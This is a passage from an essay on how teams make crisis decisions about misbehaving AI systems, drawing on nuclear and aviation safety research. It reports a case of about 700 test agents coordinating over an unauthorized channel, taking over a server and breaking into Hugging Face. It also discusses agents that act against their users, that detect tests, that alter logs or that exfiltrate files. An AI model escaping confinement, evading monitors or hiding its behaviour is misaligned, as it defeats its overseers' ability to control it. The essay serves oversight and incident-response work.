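The responders seem to have recognized a real pattern, a break-in through a software flaw, and applied the usual remedy. Their skill covered how the agents had got in but not what they would do next, which is what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July fits this explanation, because a company that hears about a break-in at a supplier naturally wonders whether it is a victim too.

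The information also did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May and the June responders had traced activity to it, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed. OpenAI has not explained why. Dunn's warning about the reactor similarly did not reach the people who trained the operators, although the delay at OpenAI was weeks rather than a year.

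OpenAI is almost the only source for these decisions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May, June and the repair. OpenAI has also not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue on 27 June, so it is unclear whether they relied on intuition, a written procedure or careful analysis.

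### The June decision without hindsight

Condemning the advice of 27 June because of what happened in July is outcome bias. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so signs of hacking would have looked less alarming there than in a test of spreadsheet skills. Misbehaving agents were not rare either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases by May in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff handled in June. If there were dozens, and none of the others led to anything serious, this one would have been hard to pick out.

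OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should" have. The second claim is much stronger, and the attack alone does not prove it.

What the responders knew on 27 June arguably justified stopping the test. They knew that agents were using an unauthorized channel and moving through the network, and they could have stopped the test without cutting off any customers, then restarted it later. OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, but finding out why supposedly isolated agents were in contact would have been worth a few days' delay. The case for stopping was even stronger on 7 July, when the responders knew that agents had taken over a server.

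### How near misses mislead

A warning can make people feel safer if nothing bad comes of it. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in 2008 with three versions of a story about a space mission. The project manager made the same questionable decisions in each, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and survived serious trouble only by luck in the third. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one who failed.

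In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same figure for the danger. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses can make a risk feel smaller even when people's estimate of the odds stays the same. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more careful if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they thought of it as one that did not happen. An incident log entry such as "contained, no customers affected" may therefore make people less careful, even if it is accurate.

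The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this can happen to a whole organization. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) covers the years before January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed on a very cold morning. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and saw the next shuttle return safely. Damage that had once alarmed them came to seem normal, and later even worse damage did too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

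She stressed that most of these people were following the rules and did not believe they were gambling with lives. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Their worry rested partly on what they had seen of the seals, but they could not prove it with numbers, so their managers overruled them. OpenAI similarly overruled testers who thought a version of GPT-4o felt off.

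In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will get used to AI misbehaviour in this way, so it won't be news when AIs try a little harder to escape. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI between May and July, but the evidence is thin. Normalization at NASA took years and left a long record of formal reviews, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within six weeks and different people handled them. Vaughan also started from a disaster, while organizations accept many oddities that never cause an accident and that few people write books about.

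### After the attack

OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the attack than to the warnings. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused some training of its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August, at what it called significant cost. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". Yudkowsky and Soares had complained that people met earlier warnings with indifference, but OpenAI's response to this one was clearly stronger.

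The most relevant change for a duty team is that responders are now expected to pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default in such cases, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who must be told of misbehaviour and who can stop a run or approve a restart, which addresses the failure to pass on the warnings. But the 30-minute rule applies only if somebody has classed the alert as severe, and a new kind of behaviour may not look severe to anyone.

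Other developers also had reason to learn from the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing too. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, including whether training had encouraged the behaviour. This would help address the problem that the July repair missed.

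Individuals learned different amounts. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organization who had scoffed at the idea that an AI would break out during a laboratory test and changed their mind after this one did. The scale surprised even Ajeya Cotra, who knew far more about such behaviour. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

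OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system did not cover the ExploitGym runs at the time, and covering them is an obvious improvement. The claim is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI also used lessons from this one to make them better at spotting the same behaviour. A fairer test would run the monitors on other companies' incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve them.

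## Whether simulated crises can supply the missing experience

Companies can stage crises for people to practise on instead of waiting for real incidents. A team can repeat an exercise as often as it likes and find out afterwards what was really going on, so it easily gets the practice and quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Valid cues are harder to supply, because a simulation contains only the regularities that its designers knew about or guessed. It can therefore train sound intuition only as far as they were right about the event. The Three Mile Island operators learned a misleading habit from a simulator with this shortcoming.

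Suppose an AI developer had written an exercise in early 2026 about agents escaping from a test. The designers might well have assumed, as Ajeya Cotra later did, that a few agents would break out separately. A duty team that ran the exercise ten times would have become quick at tracing a single escaped agent. In July the team would have had to recognize about 700 agents working together, and the practice might have made it slower to do so.

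Aviation regulators check simulators for this kind of error. For example, a simulator may have to reproduce a stall, which happens when an aircraft's wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that test pilots who have stalled the real aircraft, or a similar one, evaluate whether the simulator does this accurately. Pilots may practise only the approach to a stall in simulators that have not been upgraded to meet the American rules. Nobody could check a simulation of an unprecedented AI crisis in this way, because nobody has experienced one.

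### What people can learn from an exercise

An exercise can train people to recognize a particular event, such as a stall or a break-in. A mistake in the designers' model does the most harm in this kind of training. Exercises can also train general habits, such as asking what evidence would count against the current diagnosis. A team may be able to use those habits even if the real crisis looks nothing like the exercise.

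People can also learn practical facts about their own organization from an exercise, such as who is allowed to stop a training run and whether anyone answers the emergency number at night. Learning these facts depends little on how realistic the imagined AI system is. Even with an absurd plot, an exercise that required OpenAI's teams to share information might have exposed the gap that kept the leaders of the July response from hearing about the agents' message board.

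### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots practise emergencies more than almost anyone. To test how well that practice transfers, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies to handle in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but that pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances. Geven concluded that training leaves out an important step, recognizing an emergency in the many forms it can take.

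Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether its pilots were surprised. So they gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours and had just practised the recovery. Before the unannounced stall, the researchers told them that this part of the session was about sensory illusions. They asked the pilots to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle, so that they would be looking away when the stall began. Half the pilots had the announced stall first, and half had the unannounced one first.

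| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Pushed the nose down before making other large corrections | 16 | 6 |
| Kept the nose down firmly enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

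Fourteen pilots completed fewer of the steps when surprised, and none completed more. They did not report significantly more anxiety, so fear is probably not the main explanation. One said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. But every pilot recovered safely both times, and many missed steps even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have protected them against surprise.

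Pilots also tend to react faster in a simulator than in real flight. David Woods, who has studied people and complex machines for decades, said in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that a response that takes five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in reality. A duty team that contains a simulated incident in 20 minutes should allow more than 20 minutes for a real one.

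### Unpredictable practice

Casner's advice was to vary pilots' drills and "sometimes take them by surprise". An experiment at Delft University of Technology supports this. Twenty airline pilots spent half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light propeller plane. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated nearly identical runs. The other ten at first knew only that something would fail, and the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the timing and the wind.

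All 20 then took off from a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, a combination that nobody had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the ten with predictable practice did, and four of the other eight lost control in the air. The varied group had taken longer to identify some of the failures during practice, so an instructor who compared the groups at that point might have chosen the worse training.

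The researchers also surprised both groups with an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower, and the varied group did not do significantly better. Its pilots had apparently learned how uneven engine power affects a slow plane and could apply this in a new situation, but they showed no sign of having become better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit. The researchers also tested the pilots soon after practice, so the experiment cannot show how long the advantage lasts.

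Training may also work better if people see a problem develop. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought on a stall themselves with pilots who had to recover from one as soon as a paused simulation restarted. The first group did somewhat better at recognizing the signs of a stall, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An AI exercise that opens with someone announcing an emergency likewise gives people no practice in noticing that something is wrong.

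Some habits may carry over more widely. A researcher named Gillen trained crews to manage the period just after a startle, when people think less clearly, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that trained crews did equally well in two different scenarios. He wants such training to focus on the first 30 seconds. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* gives some support for this, finding that pilots who were more startled in a simulator processed information more slowly. Gillen has not yet shown that the benefit lasts for months, and a duty team might have to remember the training for that long.

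### Adaptive expertise

Pilots cannot rehearse every possible failure. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) argues that advanced aircraft can now get into too many different states for checklists to cover them all. Pilots will sometimes have to devise a solution themselves.

In the 1980s the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki called this ability adaptive expertise. A routine expert is fast and accurate on familiar problems. An adaptive expert also understands why the usual procedures work, and can therefore change them or invent new ones. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to develop adaptive expertise if their tasks varied, if they could experiment without serious consequences, and if the people around them valued understanding as well as quick results.

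Simulations suit this kind of learning because mistakes in them do little harm. But trainees can learn how a system works from a simulation only if whoever builds it already understands the system. The Delft researchers could build a useful exercise because engineers understand how uneven thrust turns a plane. Nobody has an equally good understanding of why an AI system comes to pursue an unintended goal. An exercise about the company's own network could still teach the duty team which connections a system needs and what happens when someone cuts them.

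### Learning from experts' choices

Klein has promoted a training method called ShadowBox, which lets people learn from experts without the experts being present. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as possible actions or pieces of information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why, compare the experts' reasons with their own, and note what they overlooked.

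Klein and others who have evaluated ShadowBox report that trainees' rankings move closer to the experts' rankings. The effect is real, but it is an increase in agreement, which is good evidence of learning when there are other grounds for thinking the experts are right, as there might be with experienced fire commanders. On an unprecedented problem, trainees could learn the experts' mistakes and score better as a result.

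A duty team could still use the method for the familiar parts of a crisis. For example, security specialists could show how they decide whether an alarm means a break-in. For judgments nobody has learned to make, the scenario could include specialists who disagree, so that trainees see which facts the disagreement depends on rather than learning a single model answer.

### Games about AI

In each of the 26 RAND games, AI had advanced faster than governments could manage it, and public trust, the economy and technical control of AI were at risk. Players had to propose an immediate response and longer-term measures. The scenarios other than "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control" covered business and civil society, European energy, and the geopolitics of energy on the Korean Peninsula.

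RAND's *Infinite Potential* gives more detail about another scenario, Societal Warfare, which RAND ran in seven two-hour sessions. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond, so RAND recommended faster ways to do this, clearer authority and better coordination between federal and state governments.

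These recommendations are sensible, but RAND partly created the difficulty of identifying the attacker, since the game's designers decided how ambiguous the evidence would be. The players' struggles show that such an attack could confuse people, but they provide little evidence of how likely a real one is to be as confusing.

Other exercises have used similar formats. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games about a robot insurgency, again with a simulated committee of presidential advisers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. Learning about procedures and contacts is more useful to senior officials than to law students, because some of the officials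 may have to manage a real crisis.

AI developers hold exercises too. In October 2026, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for an AI that damages banks, telecommunications, power or water. One subject was how to inform Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it does not treat these as inevitable. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the report gives results, such as how often teams chose badly or what the company changed afterwards.

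### Opinions and performance

RAND's findings come from players' feedback and from notes on their discussions. These can reveal a missing plan or an unclear chain of command, but they cannot show whether playing made anyone better at handling crises. Evaluations of crew resource management, which trains airline crews to communicate and share work, had a similar problem. According to *Airline Pilots' Perceptions of and Experiences in Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training*, most recorded how trainees reacted. A few also tested what trainees had learned, but many of the evaluations relied on very small samples, a single airline or weak designs.

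In The Conversation, Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka of RAND Europe make a more modest case for games, which they say will not predict the future but can expose hidden assumptions and show how people might behave under pressure. In one game about regulating AI in health care, participants typically agreed within minutes. Zwarts and Palicka count it as a success that the game brought out trade-offs so quickly. But fast agreement can mean that nobody questioned the first proposal, and players would learn the wrong lesson if they expected a real crisis to go as smoothly.

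Role-play's one measured success is in the conflict forecasts discussed earlier, where it did best. Games may therefore help the duty team anticipate what a rival company or a government will do. They are less likely to help it anticipate an AI system, because a player can imagine what she would do as an official but has little basis for guessing what an AI with an unknown goal would do.

### The danger of false confidence

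Exercises could make people worse at judging real crises if a run of easy wins makes them feel like experts, as the easy geography quiz did. Exercises also distort people's sense of how common disasters are. If every scenario involves a rogue AI, the team may start to blame ordinary faults on one. Designers can reduce both problems by including some harmless incidents, some in which the obvious diagnosis is wrong, and some whose cause is never found.

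The benefits of practice are still substantial. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and credits training with a significant improvement in safety. Better aircraft must account for much of the decline, but airlines still have good reason to keep using simulators. AI companies should hold exercises too, mainly to test their procedures and build habits such as checking a diagnosis. But success in an exercise is a poor reason to trust anyone's intuition about what a new system is doing.

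### A better test of crisis exercises

A company could test whether its exercises work by randomly assigning teams to varied exercises, predictable exercises or ordinary training. A few months later, it would test each team without notice on a real incident that the exercise designers did not know about, with the details disguised. An invented incident might share the training's assumptions. More real incidents would be available for these tests if companies logged them for outside researchers, as METR has proposed.

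Reviewers who did not know how a team had trained could then score how soon it noticed the problem, whether it dropped a wrong diagnosis, whom it told and how much damage it allowed. Some of the test incidents should be harmless, since a team that shuts everything down would otherwise get a perfect score. Team members should also state how confident they are at each stage, which would show whether the exercises had made them more accurate or only more confident.

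If training raised the share of teams that handled an incident well from 50 to 70 percent, such a study would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No developer is likely to have that many duty teams, so several companies would have to pool theirs, or each team would have to face several incidents.

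## What can replace recognition when there is no earlier case

Crisis exercises can improve a team's habits, but the team still has to make a decision when nobody recognizes the situation. Nuclear plants faced this problem after Three Mile Island, where the crew acted on a wrong diagnosis. Before the accident, workers had to diagnose the cause of a problem to know which steps to take (Lochbaum 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). The new procedures let operators control a problem "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event", according to the NRC's *Task HF4*.

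### Protecting functions whatever the cause

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) describes how this works at a plant in Alabama. Three physical barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the fuel and its metal cladding, the closed loop of coolant, and the containment building. Engineers worked out six critical safety functions that must be maintained for these barriers to hold.

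| Priority | Function | What operators must maintain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The chain reaction stays off |
| 2 | Core cooling | Coolant carries heat away from the fuel |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators take heat from the coolant |
| 4 | Integrity | The reactor vessel and coolant loop do not crack |
| 5 | Containment | The containment building holds |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of coolant stays within normal limits |

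Operators check each function with a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. For core cooling, they first check whether at least five sensors above the core read more than 1,200°F. If so, the function is red. Requiring five allows for a few broken sensors that read too high. If fewer than five read that high, operators check whether the coolant is safely below its boiling point. If it is, the function is green. Otherwise, the function is orange when the sensors read more than 700°F and yellow when they read less.

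The colour determines what operators do next:

- Red: they stop working on the accident itself and restore this function immediately.
- Orange: they finish checking the other functions, then restore the most important one that is orange.
- Yellow: they may restore the function or carry on with what they were doing.
- Green: they do nothing.

A red function always takes priority over an orange one, even if the orange one is higher on the list. If a more urgent problem appears during a repair, operators switch to it.

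The crew at Three Mile Island cut the emergency cooling because the water level in the pressurizer was too high. The Farley document puts that level under inventory, the function with the lowest priority. The core cooling tree would have shown the crew within minutes that the coolant was boiling. The document says injection should continue in that case, so the crew could have corrected their mistake without finding the leak.

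Operators still try to identify the accident, because a procedure written for a known fault is often more efficient. Meanwhile, they monitor the six functions in case their diagnosis is wrong or they never reach one. In *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Point Lepreau in Canada, with one set of procedures for causes that operators recognize and another for when critical measurements go outside their limits.

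### How well the procedures work

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied 38 cases in which crews used such procedures in simulators at two plants. In one of the two deliberately difficult emergencies, reactor coolant leaked into a neighbouring system. In the other, the plant lost its feedwater while a relief valve was leaking.

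The procedures did not fully cover either emergency. One version of the first emergency had a relevant procedure, but crews could not always reach it by following the instructions. Most crews still found the leaks with the help of diagrams and alarm printouts. In every version of both emergencies, at least one crew (about 10 percent) had trouble finding the problem and responding to it.

Crews could also rely on the procedures too much. In one version of the feedwater emergency, they were free to start a safety system if conditions got worse, but most did not realize this. The majority let the plant deteriorate until they reached more explicit instructions. The study had no crews using the older procedures, so it can't show how much the new ones helped, but it does show that people still need to understand the plant. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* adds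 that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which may lead operators to respond ineffectively.

Companies also have to keep the procedures up to date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC surveyed American plants about their guidelines for accidents that damage the core. Lochbaum, who used to teach these guidelines to NRC staff, reports that every plant had them, but only 60 percent had used them in an exercise and 47 percent had formal controls to keep them current. One plant's guidelines relied on equipment that its owner had stopped maintaining. Even when procedures identify which function to restore, workers need equipment to restore it. Workers at Fukushima had procedures of this kind but could not prevent severe damage to three reactor cores.

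### What an AI company might protect

An AI company could draw up a similar list. The one below is a proposal modeled on the nuclear procedures, and nobody has tested it.

| Function | What the duty team checks |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether staff can stop every known copy by a route the system does not control |
| Confinement | Whether the system connects only to machines it has permission to use |
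| Custody | Whether the system's own files and passwords are still secure |
| Records | Whether logs kept out of the system's reach match the ones it can alter |
| Essential services | Whether people whose safety depends on the system have a substitute |

A team could check most of these without knowing why a system was misbehaving. For example, OpenAI's staff could have treated the agents' unauthorized message board as a confinement failure in May, before anyone understood what the agents were doing with it.

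The list's main weakness is that nuclear engineers know how radioactive material can escape, but nobody has an equally good account of how AI systems can do harm. The list mainly covers escape, theft and loss of control, so the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users would have been green on all five functions. Five green results therefore do not prove that a system is safe.

### The premortem

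Once a team has a plan, it can look for flaws with Klein's premortem. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the team states its plan, then imagines that it has carried out the plan and the result was a disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down all the reasons for the failure. A facilitator then goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

A premortem works against the tendency of groups to suppress doubts once they have committed to a plan. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that it lets people show how clever they are by finding problems, rather than by producing a good plan as they normally would. It also relies on people being able to think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, which is how Kahneman and Klein summarize a finding by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to assess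 a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did.

A premortem can lower people's confidence in a plan, but this is useful only if they were too confident to begin with. Even a long list of reasons for failure may omit the real danger, because people can only list failures they can imagine. Kahneman, who likes the method, guesses that it usually leads people to adjust a plan and seldom to abandon it. A premortem therefore takes little effort and can improve a plan, but it is a poor way to choose between plans.

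### Rating the parts first

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed another method in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before looking at the evidence, a group lists the assessments its decision depends on. People then make each assessment independently, from facts, and discuss the decision as a whole only after completing them all. This makes it harder for an early impression to influence everything else.

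The idea goes back to Kahneman's time in the Israeli army, where he designed a new interview for recruits after learning that his assessments of officer candidates had almost no predictive value. Interviewers rated six traits one at a time and formed an overall impression only at the end. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), these interviews predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old ones. The final impression did about as well as the sum of the six ratings, so intuition was useful once the interviewers had delayed it.

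Independence matters because it lets people's errors cancel out. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing how many coins are in a jar. If people guess separately, the average becomes more accurate as more of them take part, but if they hear one another, each guess influences the next. He is surprised that well-informed groups so rarely begin by having everyone write a conclusion on a slip of paper.

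A team in an unprecedented crisis can't check whether it has chosen the right things to rate, as the army could by comparing its ratings with thousands of soldiers' later performance. Its members may also share the same training and so make the same mistake, even if they write down their ratings separately. The method should still reveal disagreement that would have stayed hidden if someone confident had spoken first.

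### Comparing with past events

A crisis without a precedent may still belong to a broader class of events. Kahneman once worked on a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. He asked an expert on the team how similar groups had done, and learned that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. The expert had known these facts but had not used them in his own estimate.

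Choosing the class is difficult. The duty team could compare its incident with other break-ins, other AI systems that misbehaved in tests, or other software faults, and each comparison would give a different starting estimate. Green's structured analogies, described earlier, partly address this by having experts consider several past cases.

People more often seize on one vivid case. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, describes how American officials reacted to a new strain of swine flu in 1976. The officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people got the vaccine and some of them developed a rare paralysing illness.

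Neustadt and May recommend writing down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then listing how it resembles the past case and how it differs. This takes only minutes and forces people to look for differences. The evidence for it is mostly stories about decisions whose outcomes Neustadt and May already knew, so the outcome bias described earlier could affect it. For example, the officials of 1976 might look wise if the flu had spread.

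### Small steps that can be undone

When past cases are no guide, a team can learn by acting. The best actions for this are easy to reverse, limit the harm in the meantime, and have results that would change the team's next decision. Closing the block valve at Three Mile Island met all three criteria, and the operators could have done it two hours earlier without a diagnosis.

Rudolph's study of anaesthesia residents gives this approach some support, because the successful doctors tested each diagnosis in more ways. But she did not assign doctors to that strategy, so they may have succeeded for other reasons.

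A step can also be harder to undo than it looks. After OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, it could stop them at any time, but it could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face that followed. A probe may also alert an intruder, or an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave misleadingly well. A team should therefore start with steps that restrict a system, and treat any step that gives it more freedom as potentially irreversible.

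### Rules fixed in advance

A team can also decide beforehand what it will do in certain circumstances. People can then think it through while they are calm, and nobody has to win an argument during a crisis. OpenAI's rule about pausing after 30 minutes and Dunn's rule for nuclear operators both work this way.

But a rule can be wrong for the case at hand. In the Cuban missile crisis, the agreed response to the loss of a U-2 was to bomb the missile site that shot it down, and Kennedy was probably right to hold back. Rules that limit harm and leave other options open are safer to fix in advance than rules that escalate.

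An organization can also abandon its rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models are, included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in a February 2026 rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

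That is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it has little force against disconnecting one system for a night, which would hardly help a rival. Under the old pledge, people had to decide whether their own safeguards were good enough. Under the revision, they must also estimate how far ahead of competitors they are, and experience helps little in judging rivals.

### Whether rules only repeat the past

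Klein's side of the debate could object that people write rules and formulas from past cases, so these should fail in a new situation for the same reason that intuition does. This objection succeeds against risk scores. A useful formula needs known variables, a measurable outcome, similar past cases and stable conditions, which an unprecedented crisis may not provide. Kahneman and Klein also require that the formula's benefits justify building it, which is unlikely for an event that may never recur.

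The objection is weaker against rules that protect a function, because these rules do not predict what will happen. A team does not need similar earlier cases to know that it should keep the ability to stop a system. But it does need to have chosen the right functions and to be able to measure them.

Nuclear engineers have some evidence on how well such rules carry over. In *Emergency Response Guideline Development*, Storrick (2007) examined whether 34 emergency procedures for one reactor would suit IRIS, a new design. Fourteen needed only minor changes, 16 needed a significantly different approach, and IRIS had no use for the other four. Those 16 made up about three-quarters of the pages. Yet his sample procedures for IRIS protect the same six functions as Farley's, so the goals carried over much better than the instructions for achieving them. But both reactors are cooled by pressurized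 water, and a new AI system might differ from its predecessors in more important ways.

Kahneman and Klein add that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and that this is difficult because operators become more passive when an algorithm is in charge. Written procedures may have had a similar effect on the crews who waited for an explicit instruction in the feedwater emergency.

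### What intuition is still for

These methods start only when somebody notices that something is wrong, and an experienced person will often notice before any measurement crosses a limit. Her alarm should be enough to start the checks. She will also think of explanations and actions that would not occur to a novice, and her colleagues can test these without relying on how certain she is.

Klein suggests checking an expert who has settled on an explanation by showing her a list of all the facts she has explained away. One awkward fact is easy to dismiss, but she may reconsider if there are six. The crew at Three Mile Island might have benefited from such a list.

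Sometimes there is no time for any of these methods, and people have to act on the best idea they have. Sullenberger had less than four minutes to land his plane, too little time to consult a committee. Even when time is that short, if two actions seem about equally good, people should choose the one they can reverse.

### One hour with the duty team

The duty team from the earlier example can use these methods. The hour begins at 9 p.m., when the senior member notices the file transfers, raises the alarm and says she is sure an outsider has broken in.

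**9:00 to 9:10.** The team checks its functions before discussing her theory. Confinement is red, so the team follows a rule set in advance and cuts the system's outside connections by 9:06, leaving the machines on to preserve the evidence. At one gigabit per second, at most 45 gigabytes have left, or about 2 percent of the company's two terabytes of valuable files. Customers' repairs have stopped, so someone starts phoning the customers who may depend on them tonight.

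From 9:10 to 9:20, the team looks for past cases. Its own records support the senior member's view, because stolen passwords caused most earlier transfers of this kind. But those records cover only weaker systems. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff also saw what looked like an ordinary break-in, and the agents attacked again after a restart. The team writes down how tonight's incident resembles each case and how it differs.

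From 9:20 to 9:30, four people separately judge whether the transfer was unauthorized, whether cutting the connections has stopped it, what the consequences of a night without service would be, and who is responsible. They agree on everything except the last. Their estimates of the chance that an outsider is responsible are 95, 60, 50 and 35 percent, which average 60. That leaves 40 percent for the possibility that the system started the transfers itself, because of either a bad instruction or an unintended goal.

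**9:30 to 9:45.** The senior member proposes a test. The team starts a fresh copy of the system with new passwords on an isolated machine, then gives it the same repair job and a dummy version of the unknown server. They guess that the copy would try to send files 70 percent of the time if the system was responsible, but only 5 percent of the time if an outsider was. An attempt would raise their estimate that the system was responsible from 40 percent to about 90. The copy makes no attempt, so the estimate falls to about 17 percent. The team treats this as a minimum because the copy may have recognized the test.

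**9:45 to 9:55.** The team plans to leave the system disconnected until morning and holds a premortem. One person writes that the successor, still in training, had its own internet connection. Another writes that a copy was running on a customer's machines, and a third that the system could alter its own logs. The team disconnects the successor, calls the customer and saves the logs to a separate machine.

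From 9:55 to 10:00, the team decides whether to reconnect the system tonight. Given a 17 percent chance that the system acts on its own, the team should wait if reconnecting such a system would be more than about six times as bad as a night without repairs. The team thinks it would be far worse than that, so it leaves the system disconnected and records its reasons and what it would need to learn before reconnecting. The senior member still believes that an outsider was responsible. She may well be right, and the team can investigate overnight.
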